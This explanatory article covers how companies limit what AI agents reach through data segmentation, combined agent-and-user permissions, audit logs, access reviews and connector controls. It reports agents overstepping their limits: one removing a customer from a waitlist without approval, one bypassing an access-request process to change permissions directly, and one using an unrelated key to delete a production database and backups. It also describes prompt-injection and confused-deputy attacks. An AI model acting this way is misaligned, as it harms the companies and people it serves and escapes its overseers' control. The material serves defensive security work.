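# Limiting what AI agents can reach inside a company: data segmentation, first-access alerts and access reviews

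## What problem do these controls address?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. While a chatbot answers a question with text, an agent given the same question can search a company's files, open a record, change a calendar entry or send an email on the way to its answer, without anyone specifying the steps beforehand. To be useful inside a company, an agent needs a login to the systems where the work happens, and those systems hold a lot of confidential information. Companies can limit the damage an agent can do by dividing their data so that the agent reaches only part of it, raising an alert when it first touches a sensitive system, and reviewing its permissions on a schedule.

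### How an agent connects to internal systems

The language model takes in and produces text, and cannot open anything by itself. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, connects it to other systems. When an employee types a request, the harness passes it to the model with a list of available tools, such as "search the wiki" or "read a ticket". The model's output names a tool and gives the details of the call. The harness then makes that call to the real system and returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces either another call or a final answer. An agent may repeat this loop several times, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). Many companies build the connections with the Model Context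 Protocol (MCP), a common format for discovering and using outside tools and data sources.

Booth and colleagues have in mind uses such as managing calendars, writing policy documents, analysing security data and deploying software. An agent that helps office staff with everyday tasks needs several data sources at once, and each connection needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity. Some agents have a service account, which belongs to the software rather than to a person. Others use delegated access, acting for a named person within that person's permissions.

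### Who is acting, and what the actor may do

NIST defines authentication as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device", often as a condition of access. Its glossary uses *authorization* for both the right to use a resource and the process of checking that a requested action is approved for a particular entity. A permission is a record of such a right. It allows one account to perform one kind of action on one resource, such as reading pages in the wiki.

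Korean columnist 송, in *S사 인사 데이터 노출 사고로 내다본 'AX'의 딜레마*, compares these checks to entering an office building. An employee authenticates by showing an identity card in the lobby, then carries a pass that opens the eighth floor. Whether the employee may also open the chief executive's cabinet on that floor is a separate decision.

A valid credential establishes identity and gives access to everything the account's permissions cover, whether or not the task requires it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, gives the example of a company's invoice-processing agent. The agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be permitted and the amount may fall within the payment limit, so every technical check passes. But renewal means signing a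 contract, which has legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent that job. The guide says an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone more senior, while conventional software would stop because a renewal matches none of its rules.

A more precise rule could prevent the renewal. If the payment system accepted only payments that matched an approved purchase order, the renewal would fail, and what is permitted would again match what is appropriate. OpenAI's remedy is similar. It limits authority to the task and requires independent approval for any new commitment. But such rules are hard to write in advance. Security specialists have long followed the principle of least privilege, under which an account holds only the permissions its work requires. The definition in NIST's *least privilege* entry expressly includes processes that act on behalf of users.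 The developer of a conventional payment program can list the actions it will need, but the actions an agent needs depend on what it encounters during the task. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict the required actions at deployment. A company that wants its agent to handle unforeseen cases has a reason to grant it more permissions than the foreseen cases require.

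Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) states that traditional access controls will not prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest because they sell agents, but here they are admitting a weakness in their own products.

### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI's guide distinguishes an agent's reach from its blast radius. Reach is all the data, systems and actions available to the agent, directly or through other tools and agents. Blast radius is the harm it could still do after the enforced controls have applied. In the guide's example, an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies can read sensitive customer records and send messages outside the company. Requiring a person to approve each message before it goes out shrinks the blast radius, although the agent can still read the same records. Some risk remains because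 the agent might disclose what it has read by another permitted route.

An instruction telling the agent to leave pay records alone is not an enforced limit, so it does not reduce the blast radius in this sense. The agent could still open the records if it requested them. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence.

An agent's reach is also harder to establish than its list of permissions suggests. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, describes an agent there that helps staff respond to faults in live systems. It could read production logs, which contained no personal data, post in the workplace chat program Slack, and draft a report afterwards. The worst outcome his team could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a locked-down chat channel. In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent to a newer model without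 changing its tools, permissions or prompts. Soon afterwards the agent found the cause of a fault before the responsible human had arrived, and used Slack to ask a second agent, which had access to the code, to write a repair. A person reviewed the change before it went live, but permission to post chat messages had indirectly given the first agent the ability to get code written. This is a single case, reported by Anthropic itself, but it explains why the definition of reach has to cover other agents.

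### How legitimate access goes wrong

Sometimes the agent misunderstands what its user wants or gets the facts wrong. In August 2026 the Australian press reported on an assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

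An agent's mistake can also expose data when a person acts on it. At Meta in March 2026, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on the company forum without the engineer's approval. An employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers without clearance could see large amounts of company and user data. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level, and maintained that "no user data was mishandled". According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, Meta also told reporters that the agent had done nothing except answer a question. If so, barring the agent from the exposed data would not have helped, because an employee made the change that exposed it.

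Text that an agent reads can also mislead it. The model receives the user's request and any retrieved documents together as text, and an attacker can hide instructions in a document in the hope that the agent will follow them, which is called prompt injection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden text leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent is assigned to fix a bug, but text in the code repository directs it to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. Clinton reports that such attacks succeed less often as models improve, but that some still succeed.

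Finally, a person with few permissions can get an agent with many to do what they could not do directly, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this no matter who asks. Data can leak in the same way, even without ill will. The agencies mention a calendar bot that has access to everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. A colleague with an innocent scheduling question might then learn who is meeting the company's lawyers.

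These cases don't require a stolen password. The agencies warn that when an agent misuses permissions under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the misuse is detected late.

### Why reading alone can do lasting harm

An agent that can only read data can still cause harm. A company can often repair a mistaken change, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup, and can sometimes recover a payment, but OpenAI's guide points out that disclosure cannot always be undone. HR records, for example, may hold an employee's salary, the medical reason for an absence, and a written warning from three years ago that the employee's current team doesn't know about. If a colleague reads any of this, correcting the permission afterwards will not make the colleague forget it.

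In November 2025, a large Korean biotechnology company exposed appraisal and promotion data to staff who had no permission to see it. The leak, which prompted 송's column, happened during work on the company's computer systems and involved no AI agent. The company's union claimed that the files also contained national identity numbers and material that could feed disputes over fairness. The column quotes an engineer at flex, a maker of HR software, who warns that trust in an AI system would collapse the moment an answer drew on a co-worker's salary. Because the column recommends AI built on HR platforms, flex has a commercial interest in the argument, but that does not cast doubt on the leak itself.

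Once HR data leaves the company, criminals can combine it with leaked emails to write convincing phishing messages, or use it to assemble identities and take out loans. Personnel Today's *82% of data breaches contain HR information* reports on an analysis by Lab 1, a data intelligence company, of 141 million files leaked in nearly 1,300 ransomware and breach incidents. HR data appeared in 82% of the incidents and US social security numbers in 51%. Because the sample consists of files that were already public, it shows what stolen collections tend to contain, not how often agents or anyone else leak HR records.

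An agent can create a copy of data just by reading it, even if no colleague or criminal ever exploits that access. If the model runs on an outside provider's servers, the harness may send the provider whatever the agent has retrieved. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant whose project instructions pointed it to one access token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords and a token for an internal HR system. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the entire file and sent it to an external AI service each time. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor that found the incident with its own product. By that account, the assistant was allowed to open the file but needed only one line of it. The company could at least replace the exposed passwords, which would not be possible with an employee's leaked health record.

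### Before, during and after access

In a hypothetical company of 2,000 people, an internal assistant serves 300 employees and connects to support tickets, the wiki, the chat archive, the code, sales data and HR records. Its only legitimate use for the HR records is answering questions about leave. A question such as "How many days do I have left?" requires one figure from one person's record. But if the connection opens the whole HR system, the assistant can also reach the pay, health notes and disciplinary letters of all 2,000 employees, including the 1,700 who never use it.

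An AI assistant can open private HR records when it shouldn't, even though its credential is valid and its permissions allow the request. It might open a team member's sick notes when a manager asks why a project is late. It might look up salaries because a customer's ticket contains a hidden instruction to put them in the reply, or because an employee about to negotiate a rise asks what the others on the team earn.

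The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Questions about leave are low-risk, but the rest of the HR record is sensitive, so a strict reading of this advice would keep the assistant out of the HR system altogether. The company can instead try to separate leave data from the rest in advance through data segmentation, which means dividing data into parts with separate permissions, enforced by the system that holds the data. The HR system would then return leave balances to the assistant and refuse requests for pay or health notes, whatever prompted them.

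A first-access alert warns security staff when an account uses a resource for the first time on record. If the assistant had answered leave questions for a year and then opened a disciplinary letter, the alert would notify them. They could then stop the assistant from opening more letters, but an alert that only warns would not prevent it from reading the first one.

The access review comes afterwards, on a schedule or after a change such as a new tool. A reviewer checks whether to keep, reduce or remove each of an account's permissions. At the invented company, the reviewer would compare the assistant's permissions in the HR system with its purpose there, find that answering leave questions does not require access to pay data, and narrow the connection. Until then, the assistant can still access pay data every day, even when no one asks about leave.

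## Whose permissions does an agent use, and why are they often too broad?

When an employee asks the invented company's assistant how many days of leave they have left, the assistant sends a request to the HR system on the employee's behalf. The HR system has to check the request against someone's permissions, and the company decides whose when it sets up the connection. The company can give the assistant its own account, let it use the employee's login, or have the HR system allow only what the assistant and the employee are both permitted to do.

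Many companies use more than one kind of identity for their agents. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, asked 228 IT and security professionals what identities their organisations' agents use when they act. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 52% named an application or workload identity (one that belongs to a running program), 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent, and 31% the identity of a human user. A further 12% were unsure. SecurityBrief US reports that Aembit, which sells access management software, funded the survey and helped write the questions.

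### An account of the agent's own

Suppose Dana, who works in customer support, types the question about leave. The harness calls the HR system with the credential of the agent's service account. The HR system checks that this account may read leave balances and returns the figure. It doesn't check Dana's own permissions, and it may receive her name only as a search term. If the service account may read all 2,000 balances, a request for a colleague's balance would also succeed.

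Microsoft calls this app-only access in its developer documentation. It suits automation and backup, where nobody has signed in, and work on data that does not belong to a single user. An agent that sorts incoming tickets at night needs such an account because it has no employee's login to use. App-only access also suits an agent with one narrow job, and Clinton gives the example of automated code review.

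An assistant that serves 300 people is a harder case because its account needs every permission that any of them might need through it. The account can therefore end up with more permissions than any one of them has. If a salesperson needs the sales data and a developer needs the code, the shared account can read both for either of them.

### The login of the person who asks

The company could instead let the assistant work inside Dana's own session. She signs in, the harness passes on proof of her sign-in, and the HR system treats the request as hers. It returns her balance and refuses to return a colleague's, as it would if she had opened the HR website herself. This is also less work for the company, which already maintains Dana's permissions and doesn't need to design a separate set for the agent.

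The drawback appears when the user has broad access. Ruth, an HR manager, is allowed to open the pay, health notes and disciplinary letters of all 2,000 employees. If she asks the agent to summarise next month's absences, it has all those permissions while it works, although it needs only the dates. A hidden instruction in a document could make it request the health notes, and the HR system would return them because Ruth is allowed to read them.

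### Only what both may do

The combined rule checks the agent and the person separately and requires both to have the permission:

allowed = agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions

When software acts for a signed-in user, Microsoft limits it to the permissions that the application and the user both have. *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls this overlap the "effective permission". *Understanding delegated access* explains that a call fails if either the application or the user lacks the necessary right. For example, Microsoft describes an application that has permission to read every file in an organisation. When it acts for a user called Tom, it can read only the files that Tom can already open.

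At the invented company, the sets for Dana might look like this:

- Agent = {read the wiki, read tickets, read sales data, read all 2,000 leave balances}
- Dana = {read the wiki, read tickets, edit tickets, read Dana's leave balance, read Dana's pay}
- Agent ∩ Dana = {read the wiki, read tickets, read Dana's leave balance}

Reading all 2,000 balances counts here as 2,000 permissions, one per employee, so reading Dana's own balance is in both sets. The sales data is excluded because Dana may not read it. Editing tickets and reading Dana's pay are excluded because the agent may not do either, even though Dana can do both without it.

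For Ruth, the result is wider but still excludes the most sensitive records:

- Ruth = {read the wiki, read all 2,000 leave balances, read all pay data, read all health notes, read all disciplinary letters}
- Agent ∩ Ruth = {read the wiki, read all 2,000 leave balances}

Ruth's login alone would have given the agent everything in her set. The combined rule blocks it from pay and health notes only because the agent's own set leaves them out. If the company had connected the assistant to the whole HR system, the intersection would again contain everything Ruth may read. Dana still could not use the assistant to look up a colleague's salary, but an agent working for Ruth could open any health note in the company.

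The rule also ignores the task, so when Ruth asks about one person's leave, the agent may read 2,000 balances. It checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of the other people who will see the answer. If Ruth asks in a shared chat channel, the HR system may correctly release data to her that the assistant then posts to everyone in the channel. An agent that runs overnight with no user has no user permissions to intersect with its own, so the company has to limit its service account directly.

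### How the confused deputy problem arises

The combined rule defends against the confused deputy problem, in which a "deputy" takes its instructions from one party and its authority from another, and the system that holds the data checks only the authority. This is how the insider in the example got a patching agent to delete the firewall logs.

The Hacker News describes a case at a technology and marketing company of roughly 1,000 people. The company gave a shared agent broad access to Databricks, a platform for storing and analysing data, so it could serve several roles in the marketing team. John, a new employee with deliberately limited permissions, asked the agent to analyse churn, the rate at which customers leave. Its answer included sensitive details about specific customers, which he could not have accessed himself.

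Wing Security, which sells a product for finding such gaps, contributed the article and did not name the company, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens. Giving one account broad access and then letting people with different permissions use it was a configuration choice, so the article's claim that nobody had misconfigured anything is true only in the sense that every component worked as the company had set it up.

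Under the combined rule, Databricks would have checked John's permissions too and refused access to the customer records. But John may have had a good reason to want the overall churn rate, and the agent could not have calculated it for him, because the calculation uses records he isn't allowed to read. The company would have to give him a table of totals, or let a service account do the calculation and return only the result.

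An agent can misuse its authority even when nobody is trying to trick it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an assistant his team built to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request within seconds and tried to change the permission directly. An assistant with a shared administrator account could have made that change. Vuppala recommends giving the agent a connection that can only check who has access, and having a separate service make changes after a person approves them.

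The problem can also return when one agent passes work to another. Suppose that Dana's assistant asks a reporting agent for a sales forecast, and the reporting agent has its own service account. If the assistant sends it only a text message, the sales system checks the reporting agent's permissions and Dana's limits disappear. To keep them, the rule has to include everyone in the chain:

allowed = first agent's permissions ∩ second agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions

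That requires each agent to pass on proof of who made the original request. Michael Scott, chief information security officer at Immuta, which sells data access controls, proposes a similar principle in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He argues that an agent handing over a task should give the next agent only the permissions that agent needs for its part of the work.

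### What remains in the audit log

An audit log records which account did what to which resource, and when. If the assistant has its own service account, the HR system's log shows that this account read a leave balance at 10:04. An investigator can tell that the agent did it but not who asked. Scott points out that the entry also doesn't show who authorised the access or why it was needed. The company might find out from the harness's records, if it kept them and can match them to the HR log. If several agents share the account, the investigator cannot tell from the log which of them acted.

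When an agent uses Dana's login, the log entry names Dana whether she or the agent opened the record. This matters to employees as well as investigators, because Ruth might have to explain why she opened a sick note she never asked for. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations surveyed could not clearly distinguish human activity from that of agents.

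The combined rule makes a better record possible because the system must identify both the agent and the person to check their permissions, but it still has to log both identities. Vuppala suggests OAuth Token Exchange, a standard that lets an agent act for a user under its own identity, with both identities on record. In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends logging the agent, the role it used, the resource, the action, the time and the user it acted for. Each entry should also include an identifier that links the steps of one task across systems. Microsoft warns that a log of only the model's answers is useless to investigators because it omits the calls behind them.

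### Should an agent use a person's login?

Security specialists disagree about whether an agent should ever work under an employee's identity. Clinton describes a spectrum at Anthropic. At one end, an agent has a service account, does a single job and uses no human identity. At the other, an employee uses a chat window or a personal agent such as Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, under their own credentials. Clinton accepts the second arrangement because the employee is accountable for the outcome, as with anything else they do under their login. He is more worried about the middle of the spectrum, where an agent uses someone's delegated identity in systems that person is not watching, and it is unclear who is accountable if something goes wrong.

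OpenAI advises companies to keep agents' identities separate from employees' identities, even when an agent works closely with one user. The company can then monitor the agent's actions separately, set limits suited to software, and cut off the agent without locking the employee out. OpenAI also recommends that the audit trail connect the person who started the work with the agent, the task, the action and its effect.

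Scott regards an agent as a less trusted identity than its user and thinks it should not inherit all the user's privileges, even when the user is entitled to the data. An agent may try approaches to a task that would not occur to a person, or connect information that a person would overlook.

These positions differ less in practice than they seem to. An administrator of Claude Cowork chooses which systems it can connect to, and can remove individual actions, such as sending or deleting, for everyone in a given role. An employee who is allowed to delete records can then be working with an agent that is not, which has much the same effect as the combined rule. Clinton also wants companies to be able to tell an agent's actions from its user's. Cowork can send each tool call to a company's monitoring system with the user's identity, although in July 2026 Anthropic's formal audit logs did not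 yet include this activity.

They still differ over how much a company can rely on a person's accountability. Accountability gives the company someone to answer for the outcome, but it does not stop the agent from opening a health note. Ruth sees the finished summary of absences and may not know which files the agent opened to write it. OpenAI and Scott's position is therefore stronger for HR records. Clinton's arrangement is much less risky when the agent only tidies up notes on an employee's own laptop. All three positions come from companies that sell in this market, and none of these companies provides figures on which arrangement leads to fewer incidents.

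In its July guidance, Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity instead of a shared password or a reused service account. Each agent should also have a written statement of what it may do and why, and a named human owner responsible for approvals and incident response. Its roles should match small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket. Microsoft also recommends keeping the identity stable and making any extra permissions temporary.

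Giving an agent its own identity does not by itself prevent the confused deputy problem. The marketing agent that answered John could have had its own account, a named owner and a written purpose and still shown him the customer records. The company also has to decide whether the agent acts under its own permissions, its user's or a combination, and Microsoft observes that teams consistently fail to settle this clearly.

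### How often do agents go beyond their purpose?

Most figures on this come from companies that sell access controls. *The AI Enforcement Gap* (Delinea, September 2026), a report from one such company, draws on surveys of 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 employees outside IT in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. Among the IT and security leaders, 87% said an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year.

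Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that only about three quarters of the 87% described the access as confirmed, or roughly 65% of all leaders surveyed. The words "AI tool or agent" can also cover a chatbot that takes no actions, so these figures are not for agents alone. A leader whose company had one minor case in a year would also give the same answer as one whose company had hundreds.

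An earlier survey by SailPoint, which also sells identity software, had a similar headline result. For SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025), the research firm Dimensional Research surveyed 353 people with security responsibilities at companies with 1,000 or more employees, and gave them a token payment. It asked what actions their company's agents had performed "beyond its intended scope", and respondents could choose several answers. 39% chose "accessed unintended systems" and 33% chose "accessed inappropriate data", while 20% said their agents had never performed an unintended action.

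SailPoint subtracted that 20% from 100% and reported that 80% of companies had experienced unintended actions. One of the listed actions, chosen by 26%, was using the internet, which may have done no harm. In the report's text, SailPoint changed "unintended systems" to "unauthorized systems", which suggests that an agent broke through a restriction, but an agent can reach an unintended system with a valid permission. The base of the 80% is also unclear, because 18% of respondents said that their company did not use agents or that they did not know, and SailPoint does not explain how they fit into this question.

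The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference between 80% and 87% does not show that the problem grew. Survey results also depend heavily on what counts as a problem. In a third survey, Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, including 36% that caught a near-miss before it did damage and 29% that reported measurable business impact. Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents, surveyed IT and security leaders with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates.

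In the same survey, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, only 57% had moderate or high confidence that their agents had suitable access. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 74% of the Alliance's respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary. These are opinions, and none of the four surveys compared the permissions that agents held with those they used. But it is hard to see how 94% could be right if only a third of companies apply least privilege.

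### How excess permissions build up

Some of an agent's excess permissions predate the agent. Employees often keep access from past roles and temporary projects. In a survey of more than 2,900 cybersecurity decision-makers by Palo Alto Networks (2026), a security vendor, 96% reported that human identities had access far beyond what their roles required. An employee may have forgotten about an old permission or have no interest in using it, but an agent that works under that employee's login inherits the permission immediately and may use it if it seems helpful for a task.

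According to Clubic's account of the Delinea survey, in half of cases the company lets an agent act with the rights of the person who launched it instead of giving it limited rights of its own. The agent cannot exceed its user's permissions, but as Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* points out, those permissions may include privileges that the user has collected over years and that have nothing to do with the agent's assignment.

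Pilot projects can also leave agents with overly broad permissions. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because this is quick and the agent only needs to look for problems. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems too, which requires permission to make changes, so it grants another broad role instead of redesigning the first. Other teams start with full administrator rights to get a pilot working and never cut them back. Microsoft also warns that access to email, files, tickets and code may look harmless when a team approves each connection separately, but together these connections let an agent combine information and take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

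The people who understand the data may not see the request for access. When SailPoint asked how agents' identities differ from humans', 35% of respondents said that agents' access did not require approval from teams outside IT, and 34% said that agents received access faster. In the Delinea survey, 34% of IT leaders acknowledged that the most recent access granted to an AI had gone through a business team without oversight or an employee without formal approval. Scott argues that data owners need a say in access decisions, because a security chief does not necessarily know whether a particular dataset is appropriate for a particular task. At the invented company, an IT administrator could connect the assistant to the whole HR system without realising that this also gives it access to disciplinary letters.

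Finally, permissions often stay active after the task is done. Security specialists use the term "standing access" for permissions that remain active whether or not any task needs them. Microsoft notes that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. In the Delinea survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI's access when a session ended. Some organisations wait for a scheduled removal or an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tool. Part of the reason may be technical. In a separate survey of about 2,000 IT decision-makers, which Delinea published in March 2026, 59% said they lacked a workable alternative to standing privileged access for agents and other software identities.

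An agent can keep its access after the company stops using it. Cequence reports that companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of these pilots left working credentials behind. Some respondents to another Delinea survey, of 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the United States and Britain, reported agents that kept running after the employee who deployed them had left.

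A forgotten credential can be dangerous even if its owner never uses it again, because another agent may find it. Clubic reports that in April 2026, a coding agent at a company called PocketOS ran into a credential error while working in a test environment. It found an access key unrelated to its task and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds.

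## How is data divided so that an agent reaches only part of it?

When Ruth asks the assistant about absences, the combined rule for agent and person blocks access to health notes only if the assistant's own permissions exclude them. Excluding them requires the HR system to have separate permissions for health notes and leave balances. If the system stores both in one record and controls access only to the whole record, no setting will give the assistant one without the other.

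### From finding the data to enforcing the boundary

To segment its data, a company has to find the sensitive parts, classify them, decide where the boundaries go, attach permissions to each part, and have the system that holds the data enforce those permissions.

Finding the data takes work because people copy it to other places. At the invented company, salaries belong in the HR system, but someone may also have attached a salary spreadsheet to a ticket or pasted a figure into a chat. *Agent Access Management (AAM)* (Patel, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance blog post, argues that companies must know where their sensitive data is before they can govern agents, because an agent's identity does not reveal which data is at risk. The post offers no measurements, but its reasoning is sound because a company cannot put a boundary around data it has not found.

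Classification sorts data by the harm that disclosing it would do. The company might class leave balances as internal, pay as confidential, and health notes and disciplinary letters as restricted. It has to classify each field by its content, not by the name of its table. A table called "leave" may hold both the leave balance and the reason for each absence, which can be medical, so the two fields belong in different classes.

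The company then lets the assistant's account read only leave balances in the HR system, and the system checks every request against that permission. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a paper on agents that query company databases, places these checks outside the language model and before the query runs. The paper separates three questions: whether the user may access the person or thing being asked about, whether the user's role covers that area of the business, and which fields the system must hide.

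Even simple requests need a permission check before the assistant replies. Suppose a manager asks how much leave Kim has left, and the company employs three people called Kim. The assistant might ask which one the manager means and list all three with their departments, information the manager may not be allowed to see. A request can also be partly allowed. If Dana asks for her own leave balance and Ruth's salary, the system should return the balance and refuse the salary.

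### How fine should the boundary be?

A company can draw a boundary around a whole system or a single field, and it can grant permission to read data separately from permission to change it. Finer boundaries give the agent less unnecessary access, but they depend on more information that someone has to keep correct.

| Boundary | Example at the invented company | What the company has to maintain |
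|---|---|---|
| Whole system | The assistant may use the wiki but not the HR system | One decision per system |
| Table | It may read the leave table but not the pay table | A check whenever someone adds a table or moves data |
| Row | It may read Dana's row when Dana asks | An accurate link between each login and each record |
| Column | It may read the balance but not the reason for absence | A decision on every new field |
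| Document label | It may read files marked "internal" but not "restricted" | A correct label on every file, including new and edited ones |
| Single action | It may read a ticket but not delete it | A check whenever a tool gains new actions |

A whole-system boundary is the easiest to set up, but it would stop the assistant from answering questions about leave. Row and column boundaries suit databases, where rows already separate employees and columns separate pay from leave. They work poorly for a folder of letters, where one file may mention five people, so companies use labels or permission lists for documents.

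Permission lists are laborious to maintain when people change jobs. Microsoft notes that without built-in support, developers have to write the filters by hand, work out who belongs to groups within groups, and adjust the logic whenever someone's role changes. Incorrect labels can also undermine protection. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) surveys protections for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. It reports that some defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the document labels were randomly corrupted. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that access and privacy controls commonly make retrieval less useful, slower or less accurate. Neither survey estimates the staff time required, which is probably a larger burden for most companies.

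### Rules based on roles and on attributes

Writing a separate permission for every employee and every record would be unmanageable, so companies use general rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles, from attribute-based access control, which bases decisions on facts about the user, the data, the action and the circumstances.

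A role-based rule might be "HR managers may read pay data". Ruth can read pay data only while she holds that role. Such rules are easy to check because a reviewer can list the roles and see who holds each one. They become awkward when access depends on a relationship. If the company has 100 teams and each manager may see only their own team's leave records, it needs 100 roles, such as "manager of support team 4".

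One attribute-based rule could replace them: "a user may read a leave balance if the HR system names that user as the employee's manager". When Dana moves to another team, her new manager gains access and her old one loses it without anyone editing a permission. But if HR forgets to update the manager field, her old manager keeps access, and checking the rule won't reveal the mistake.

The assistant can use both a role and an attribute-based rule. A "leave assistant" role would let it read leave balances but no other HR data, and the attribute-based rule would determine whose balance it may read, depending on who is asking.

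### The HR records before and after

To see how much each measure contributes, suppose the HR system holds one leave balance, one pay record, one set of health notes and one disciplinary file for each of the 2,000 employees, 8,000 items in total. Dana may read her own leave balance and pay record, while Ruth may read all 8,000 items.

| Arrangement | Items within reach when Dana asks | Items within reach when Ruth asks |
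|---|---|---|
| Whole HR system, only the assistant's permissions checked | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Whole HR system, combined rule | 2 | 8,000 |
| Leave balances only, only the assistant's permissions checked | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Leave balances only, combined rule | 1 | 2,000 |

For Dana, the combined rule accounts for most of the reduction in what the agent can reach. For Ruth, it blocks nothing until the company separates leave data from the rest, which puts 6,000 items out of the agent's reach.

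Reducing Ruth's remaining 2,000 items further would require task-scoped access, which ends with the task. Dividing the data also means the assistant can no longer answer some questions. If an employee asks why HR refused a leave request and the reason is in a disciplinary letter, the assistant has to refer the employee to HR.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a boundary

The company could skip this work by writing "never open pay data" in the assistant's standing instructions, but the protection would then depend on how the model interpreted each request.

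*ARBITER* (2025) tested such judgments by using a language model to enforce role-based rules on retrieval, checking both the input and the output. It was 85% accurate on synthetic roles and documents, which the researchers acknowledge is not yet good enough to deploy. They excluded larger hosted models because they wanted ones that companies could run on their own machines, and a current model would probably do better. But even a filter that was right 99% of the time would make about ten mistakes in 1,000 requests, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets through.

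Filters that infer meaning have a similar weakness even when nobody is attacking them. *Protection Is Not One Event* describes a confidentiality filter whose recall, the share of relevant cases it catches, fell to 74.35% when users did not name the project they were asking about. A permission check in the HR system compares the account and the requested field with a list, so the wording of the request does not affect the result.

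Clinton gives another reason not to rely on prompts. More capable models don't need elaborate instructions, so developers remove those instructions from later versions of an agent. If one of them served as a security control, the agent loses that control.

An access rule can also lose detail before it reaches the system that enforces it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send one approved summary to Alice. A document it reads contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The agent can use facts from the document in the summary, but the document has no authority to add a recipient. The company's policy correctly names Alice, but the agent's credential only grants permission to send mail, so the mail service accepts it and delivers the message to Bob as well. To prevent this, the mail service or a component that handles the request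 before it has to check the recipient and the content.

### Connectors and single actions

Anthropic's documentation for its product Claude shows how a company can restrict which systems an agent can reach and which actions it can take without rebuilding its databases. Claude reaches other applications through connectors. According to Anthropic, before an employee can use a connector, an owner of the company's account must add it, the employee's role must include it, and the employee must link their own account. In some cases the company can replace the last step with central authorisation.

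The list of approved connectors is an allowlist, so the agent can't use any connector that isn't on it. Clinton points out that choosing the connectors also means choosing the data the agent can reach.

Within a connector, an administrator can restrict individual tools. Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* lists three levels. "Always allow" lets members skip confirmation, "Needs approval" requires them to confirm each call, and "Blocked" prevents Claude from seeing or calling the tool. An administrator could let Claude draft emails but not send them. Clinton recommends this as a default for an agent that handles email and also reads web search results. If a company fears that an agent will delete its production database, he advises removing the delete action from the agent's tools.

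That closes only one route. Clinton warns that Claude for Chrome, which works in a browser, and Claude Code, which can run commands, are less restricted. An agent could delete the same database through an engineer's browser or command line. Preventing this would require changing the engineer's permissions in the database itself or giving the agent a separate account.

When a member has several roles, Anthropic applies the most permissive setting. If Dana's "support" role blocks deleting tickets and her "project lead" role always allows it, Claude can delete tickets for her. The organisation-wide policy for each tool limits what any role can allow, so blocking deletion there overrides both roles. Custom roles affect only members whom the company has set to "Custom". Everyone else has every connector that the organisation has enabled, subject to the same organisation-wide policy. A limit that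 must apply to all staff therefore belongs in that policy.

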